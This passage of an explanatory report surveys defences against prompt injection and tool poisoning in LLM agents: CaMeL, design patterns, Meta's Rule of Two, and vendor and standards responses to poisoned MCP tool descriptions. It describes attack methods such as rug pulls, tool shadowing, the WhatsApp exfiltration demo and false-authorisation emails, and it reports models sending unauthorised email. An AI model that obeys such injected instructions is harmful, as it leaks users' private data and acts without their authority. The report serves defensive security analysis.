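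Tasks are harder still when each step depends on what the agent has just found. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended work. DRIFT's developers had an interest in that comparison, but *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that nearly all defences with near-perfect results on older benchmarks struggled on its tasks.

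Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that each policy examines one tool call at a time, so it can't enforce rules about a whole run, such as "every incident ticket must eventually be resolved". Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the program against such rules before any tool runs. If it finds a possible run that would break a rule, it sends that example back to the privileged model, which revises the plan.

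CaMeL also trusts whatever the privileged model reads while planning, including tool definitions. A poisoned definition could therefore influence the plan, so CaMeL still needs those definitions to be pinned and checked. An agent's memory can also turn untrusted text into trusted guidance, so *The Devil is in the Context* calls for separate controls on what the agent stores and reuses.

The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a system can be vulnerable even if every agent in it runs CaMeL, because one agent may treat another's message as a trusted request. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. The rate fell to zero when they made agents pass instructions and data through separate channels. GPT-5.5 had a rate of zero even without these defences, which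 the researchers attribute at least partly to the benchmark's use of fixed attacks.

None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues beat was a design of this type. But Narisetty and colleagues warn that such designs have mostly been tested against fixed attacks, which also made the earlier defences look strong. They ran a small adaptive test of Progent, a related system that checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. On a small model, Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but the test used only one handwritten attack template, and the researchers leave stronger automated attacks for later work.

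### Simpler designs and what they give up

CaMeL is the most elaborate of several designs that restrict an agent after it has read untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six, all based on the principle that untrusted input should never be able to trigger an action with harmful consequences. Each gives up some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive.

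| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that the developer didn't foresee |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading tool output | Changing course after finding something unexpected |
| Map-reduce | A separate model instance reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that can't be split into separate documents |
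| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text | Plans that depend on the meaning of that text |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before reading untrusted data, as in CaMeL | Open-ended tasks that no program can anticipate |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Answers that draw on the full wording of the prompt |

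For an email assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect planning in advance to have little downside, because an email's content should seldom determine which tools the assistant uses. The protection is incomplete because, if the plan includes sending a reply, hostile text may still affect what the reply contains. The map-reduce pattern is stricter, and the CaMeL program for the mailbox run partly follows it, with a separate query for each email.

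Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that developers can apply without redesigning the whole agent. Unless a person or another reliable check supervises it, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change something or communicate externally. The list resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers agents that can do damage without sending data out.

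The assistant in the mailbox run has all three properties because it reads strangers' emails, has access to a private mailbox and can mark messages as read. Its developer could remove the tool that marks messages as read, but the user would then have to tidy the inbox by hand. The developer could instead limit the assistant to trusted senders, but it would then miss messages from new clients. Running the assistant on an empty test mailbox would also satisfy the rule, but the assistant would then be useless to the user.

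An assistant that follows the rule can still give a false answer, and Meta says the rule doesn't address such lower-consequence outcomes. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the security company Pillar Security and an OWASP contributor, calls the rule a helpful heuristic but notes that attacks have worked with only two of the three properties present. He also says that lists of pre-approved commands have sometimes made attacks easier, because the agent already had permission for everything the attacker needed.

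### Asking the user

Most of these designs eventually send difficult cases to a person. If the assistant asks before it sends, deletes or moves anything, an attentive user can stop many attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this is a modest burden in a desktop email program, where the user expects to review a draft anyway. Reviewing actions is much harder through a voice assistant, and a user asked to approve shell commands may not understand them.

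Approval requests take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Frequent requests also make the check less reliable, because people start to approve everything. Willison and Meta both warn about this, though neither gives figures for how often users approve harmful actions. Asking only about unusual cases should help. Under CaMeL, for example, a message to a known colleague could go out without approval.

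Even careful users can approve only what they can see. They may miss private data hidden in a draft. In the mailbox run, if the attack affected only the summary, they would never be asked about the client's deadline.

### The argument that agents will remain vulnerable

Hardly anyone in the field now promises a complete fix. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The usual reason given is that language models can't reliably separate instructions from data, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that even perfect separation would not be enough.

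They begin from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the same flow of information can be proper in one setting and improper in another. Whether it is proper depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what authority it moves. They apply the same test to an agent's actions. For example, an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email may contain no instruction to the agent, but whether the agent should pay depends on whether the approval is real or the sender invented it.

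Their argument has three premises:

- The right action depends on facts about the world, such as whether somebody gave permission.
- The agent can't verify all of those facts before it has to decide.
- An attacker can sometimes produce a situation that looks exactly like a legitimate one, including everything the agent is able to verify.

If all three hold, the agent has the same information in the honest case and in the attack, so it must act with the same probability p in both. It carries out the attack with probability p and refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to 1, so making the agent stricter lowers the first only by raising the second by the same amount. Better training can't remove this trade-off, because the information needed to tell the two cases apart isn't in the context window.

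Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how easily false context misleads current models. They had an automated attacker revise its emails to an assistant that ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had permission to read email but not send it. Unrevised emails caused the assistant to send email in 0.67% of cases, and revised ones in 96.7%. The best revised emails also worked on other models without further changes, at rates from 63.3% for GPT-5.4 to 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. The test was demanding because the attacker had up to 45 tries per scenario and could read the assistant's system prompt.

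These attacks don't prove the theorem's third premise, since a check on the claimed authorisation would have exposed many of the false claims. The researchers say the theorem doesn't establish that indistinguishable cases will always exist, because that depends on what each agent can verify. They expect such cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy, but this is a reasonable forecast rather than a proven result, so the word "may" in their title is important.

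One reply to their argument is that attacks are succeeding less often. A business can tolerate some fraud, so an agent that fails very rarely may be worth using even if it can never be perfect. An employee who receives the refund email faces the same uncertainty. But a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence that an agent will resist false claims that sound ordinary, as the jump from 0.67% to 96.7% shows. Newer models may handle such claims better, but no model can detect a lie when it lacks the information needed to do so.

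Another reply is based on designs such as CaMeL, which don't need the model to recognise an attack because software outside the model limits what the attack can do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that an agent isolated from outside text would also ignore a genuine approval. If the user's request and the policies don't allow an email to authorise a refund, the agent won't pay it even when the email is genuine.

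Much of this disagreement concerns how often an agent has to rely on claims it can't check. The refund agent could look up the approval in a finance system that the sender can't alter. The attack would then look different from the honest case, so the theorem wouldn't apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that such checks work, and suggest signed messages, external records and questions to the user. But they object that each check covers only some of the claims an attacker could make.

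Clearer instructions from the user can also remove some of the uncertainty. In another of their experiments, a single email thread contained one request that the assistant was authorised to carry out and one that it wasn't. GPT-5.4 carried out the unauthorised request in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that messages to outsiders needed approval, both rates fell to zero. The rate for GPT-5.2, an older model, fell from 65% to 12%.

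Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees, but they think narrower agents can do useful work safely. An assistant can sort emails without relying on the claims in them, but one that pays refunds must verify that the approval is real. If no trustworthy record exists, it may have to wait for the head of department to confirm the approval by phone.

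## Who is responsible for stopping a poisoned tool?

Software can compare a tool's definition with the version the user approved, using very little computation and no language model. Yet none of the twelve frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli audited makes this comparison or inspects descriptions in any other way. They sent five reports about MCP tool handling to four organisations, which rejected all five. Each organisation argued for leaving the work to someone else, and some of the arguments are good.

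### The five rejected reports

One report went to the MCP project, which maintains the software development kits (SDKs) for building clients and servers. The others concerned the frameworks LangChain, Microsoft's AutoGen, and deepset's Haystack.

| Product | Subject of the report | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| MCP SDK | Rug pulls | The host should review tool calls |
| LangChain | Authenticity of data from servers | The library should pass on what it receives unchanged |
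| LangChain | Validation of tool inputs | The software works as intended |
| AutoGen | Changes to a tool's schema | The attacker must already control a server, and the documentation describes servers as trusted |
| Haystack | Tool poisoning | The server is part of a trusted configuration, and users should vet it |

Shaikh and Montaruli quote the replies only in part, so the vendors may have given further reasons. The second LangChain report was about code that skips checking a call's arguments against the tool's schema, not about poisoning. That check would catch a number in place of a date but not a hostile sentence. AutoGen is a separate project from AG2, the framework the researchers used in their tests.

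The researchers conclude that no one at any layer takes responsibility for agent security. Their evidence is narrower, because none of the reports concerned a finished host application or a language model. In its reply, the MCP project assigns the responsibility to hosts, but most of the applications that Huang and colleagues tested did not check descriptions automatically.

### Review by the host

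The MCP developers replied that hosts should guard against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls, and that "a notification the attacker controls" is no protection. They are right about the notification, because only honest publishers would follow a stricter rule about notifications. The host is also better placed than the SDK to judge a call, because it has the user's request, the tools from every connected server and the call itself, which it can block before it runs.

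But a host that reviews only calls may miss a poisoned definition. In Invariant Labs' shadowing experiment, the call to the trusted email tool looked normal apart from the recipient's address. A host that keeps no copy of the approved definition also can't detect later changes to it.

An SDK could keep that copy and alert the host to any change, without relying on the server's notices. The host would still decide what to do, but host developers wouldn't each have to build the comparison. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend that clients store fingerprints this way. In its reply, as they quote it, the MCP project explains why notices don't help but gives no reason against fingerprints.

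### Passing information on unchanged

LangChain replied that its library should pass on information exactly as the server supplies it, and that "this is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Such a library serves many applications that its developers know nothing about. LangChain had about 126 million downloads a month in May 2026, so a filter that wrongly blocked harmless tools would disrupt many products. If the library rewrote suspicious descriptions instead, it could break tools and remove evidence that a later check might need.

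The researchers' own scanner missed more than half of the attack scenarios and raised some false alarms, which gives LangChain some support. However, the scanner judges the wording of descriptions, so its results are not evidence against detecting changes. A library can compare fingerprints, report a difference and still pass the text on unaltered. A framework can also reject a definition without understanding it, as Pydantic AI already does when two tools have the same name.

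Shaikh and Montaruli interpret LangChain's position as leaving validation to model providers, although the passages they quote don't mention providers. They object to relying on the model because no provider guarantees resistance to injection in its contracts, and an update could make a model less resistant without the framework detecting it.

### Is an MCP server a trusted component?

Microsoft and deepset reject the assumption that the attacker controls a server. Every security design has to trust some of its parts, and a developer who connects an agent to a server has chosen that server. deepset expects users to vet an MCP server as they would any other third-party API, though it agreed to explain the implications more clearly in its documentation.

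This argument is strongest for servers that run on the user's own machine. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* refers to a list of intentional behaviours that the project does not treat as vulnerabilities. The project explains that a client starts a local server as a program, possibly with the client's own privileges. A malicious server can therefore run any code its publisher chooses, and could open the user's files directly, without prompt injection.

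Shaikh and Montaruli ran all their test servers locally, where a dishonest publisher has the least need for a poisoned description. They note that the same descriptions are sent over remote connections, which they did not test.

The argument is much weaker for remote servers. A remote weather service can't open the user's mailbox, but its tool description may get the agent to do so with the user's permissions. A user who trusts a publisher to report the weather has not agreed to let it direct the mail tool. The agent gives the server access it would not otherwise have, as in the confused deputy problem.

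The researchers' main answer is that people install servers from public registries and shared configuration files, so an attacker only has to publish a malicious one and wait. A post about tool annotations by Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed. A "trusted" server may therefore be one that somebody installed after reading a short summary. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), servers report their own names, the protocol does not verify them, and software should not rely on them for security decisions.

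It is less clear how often that trust is misplaced. Kraishan's search of public source code found no openly worded tool poisoning, though it would have missed disguised attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey in which 40.55% of 7,973 remote servers had no authentication as a sign that their threat model is realistic. But the fact that strangers can use a server without logging in doesn't show that its publisher is dishonest.

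Even careful vetting may not be enough, because a tool's description can change after someone approves the tool. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describes a demonstration by Invariant Labs that used a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use. The client then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages.

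deepset's comparison with ordinary programming interfaces also breaks down here. An outside interface can change and start returning bad data, but a conventional program does not take new orders from the interface's documentation. An agent may do so, because the description is both the documentation and part of the model's input.

Microsoft's *MCP03* illustrates tool poisoning with a document summariser that a developer finds on GitHub, and compares it to a browser extension that secretly reads every page. The example shows that Microsoft considers a poisoned public server a realistic threat, which is consistent with the company's reply about AutoGen if developers vet the servers.

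### Why some weaknesses get a fix

Vendors do repair other weaknesses in MCP software. MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers during development, accepted input without verifying it, so an attacker could run code remotely by sending crafted messages. The developers fixed the weakness in version 0.14.1, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-49596. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, the company OX Security identified 14 catalogued vulnerabilities in MCP software.

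MCP Inspector's developers could stop it from running untrusted code without removing anything useful. A framework, however, has to pass tool descriptions to the model so that the model can select a tool. A complete patch would therefore have to recognise hostile descriptions, and no available scanner does that reliably. Every product with the same design has this weakness, so updating one leaves the others exposed.

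EchoLeak has features of both kinds of weakness. Microsoft fixed the way data left Copilot, but the underlying model still could not reliably separate instructions from data. A vendor can therefore close one route to harm in its own product even when the general weakness remains.

Some problems with poisoned tools could get the same treatment. An approval dialog that hides a stolen key is a fault in one application, and so is the way Cursor runs whichever of two identically named tools comes first in its list. The lack of change detection is better described as a missing feature than as a bug. A vendor might refuse to issue a vulnerability number for something that is a design property rather than a flaw, but that is a poor reason not to add the feature.

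### What the MCP specification requires

The MCP specification uses capital letters to show the strength of a provision. An implementation has to follow a MUST in order to conform, while a SHOULD is a recommendation that it may set aside for a good reason. These are the main security provisions for tools in the July 2026 text from Model Context Protocol:

| Party | Provision | Strength |
|---|---|---|
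| Server | Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs | MUST |
| Client | Treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | MUST |
| Client | Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, and show the inputs before a call | SHOULD |
| Client | Validate results before the model reads them, and log tool use | SHOULD |
| Client | Distinguish between tools from different servers that share a name | SHOULD |

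The server has the most firm duties, but in a tool poisoning attack the server belongs to the attacker. The client's only firm duty in the table concerns annotations, which are optional hints such as whether a tool only reads data. That duty doesn't cover the free-text description, where most of the tested attacks put their instructions. The specification also leaves each client to decide which servers to trust.

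The general overview in the November 2025 version of Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) includes a rule that hosts must get the user's consent before any tool runs. The rule is less binding than it looks, because its "must" is in lower case and the same page gives the word its formal meaning only in all capitals.

MCP has some normative security requirements, although an individual's draft on the website of the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, states that it has none. These requirements do little about poisoned descriptions and have no legal force. A client that ignores a MUST fails to conform to the specification, but nothing in the protocol stops people from using that client.

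The most recent revision of the Model Context Protocol specification appears to be that of 28 July 2026. Its list of changes includes nothing about vetting or pinning tool descriptions. The security improvements in the release announcement concern authorisation. For example, clients must check which authorisation server issued a response and must not reuse credentials with a different one. These rules protect the login process, but a correctly authorised server can still supply a poisoned tool.

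The draft rule against varying a tool list between connections is now final, but the list may still depend on the caller's permissions and change over time, so a rug pull remains possible. Servers must now also state how long a client may treat a list as fresh. Reusing a stored list may delay when a client receives a hostile change, but the client gets no warning that the tool's definition has changed.

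### What OWASP, the NSA and the Frontier Model Forum ask

OWASP's *MCP Top 10* is still in beta, the third of five planned phases. Its MCP03 entry defines tool poisoning as an adversary compromising tools, plugins or their outputs to feed the model malicious, misleading or biased context. The definition is broad enough to include hostile search results as well as hostile tool descriptions. The entry gives security teams a shared name for the risk but does not assign responsibility for preventing it.

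The NSA (2026) guidance, released on 20 May, is mainly for organisations that adopt MCP, though parts of it address developers. The NSA observes that an approved server can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without further approval from the user. It advises adopters to choose maintained projects, give server code their strictest audit, keep an inventory of what they run, and log every tool call with its exact parameters. It also advises them to be wary of letting agents discover new tools unless something verifies where the tools come from.

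The guidance recommends local servers for private data because they reduce the risk of leaks. This advice alone could make matters worse, since a malicious local server can run code on the user's machine. The guidance therefore also recommends isolating each tool from the rest of the system, denying it access it doesn't need, and filtering outgoing connections. These measures would limit the damage even if nobody noticed that a tool's description was hostile.

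The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, treats security as a shared responsibility in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. Model developers have to keep working on defences against prompt injection and memory poisoning. Deployers, who offer agents to users, can isolate the agents, restrict their permissions, validate inputs and outputs, and monitor for unusual behaviour. Users decide what to use an agent for and how much access to give it. The brief shows that model developers, at least, accept some responsibility.

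It is much vaguer about frameworks, which it calls harnesses. Its list of responsibilities defines tool and harness providers but gives them no duties, so LangChain could accept the whole list without changing its position. Later, however, it describes the harness as a "natural control point" for monitoring, verification and enforcement, because an agent's actions pass through it.

OWASP's list and the Forum's brief are voluntary, and the NSA presents its measures as recommendations. A company could still require its suppliers to follow any of them by writing them into a contract.

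### Proposals for the protocol and around it

In March 2026, five proposals for new tool annotations or related features were open, including a draft from GitHub and OpenAI on marking trust and sensitivity. With such labels, a client could require approval when a session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. But Model Context Protocol warns that an untrusted server can provide false annotations, and advises developers to rely on firm controls such as sandboxing for guarantees.

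The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project also has a security group. According to the group's page, its remit includes working out what proof of identity a server should give before a client uses it. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), an outside draft that is not part of MCP, proposes signing tool definitions without altering the core protocol. A signature would reveal tampering by a third party but not a hostile description signed by its own publisher, so someone would still have to review what the publisher wrote.

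Organisations can also put a check between the client and the server. Microsoft rejected a report about schema changes in AutoGen, but its *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a separate gateway to detect such changes. The gateway compares tool schemas with a stored baseline, rates the severity of any change and denies access if one of its own components fails. An organisation that uses such a gateway doesn't have to wait for its framework's developers, but it has to run the gateway and decide which changes to accept.
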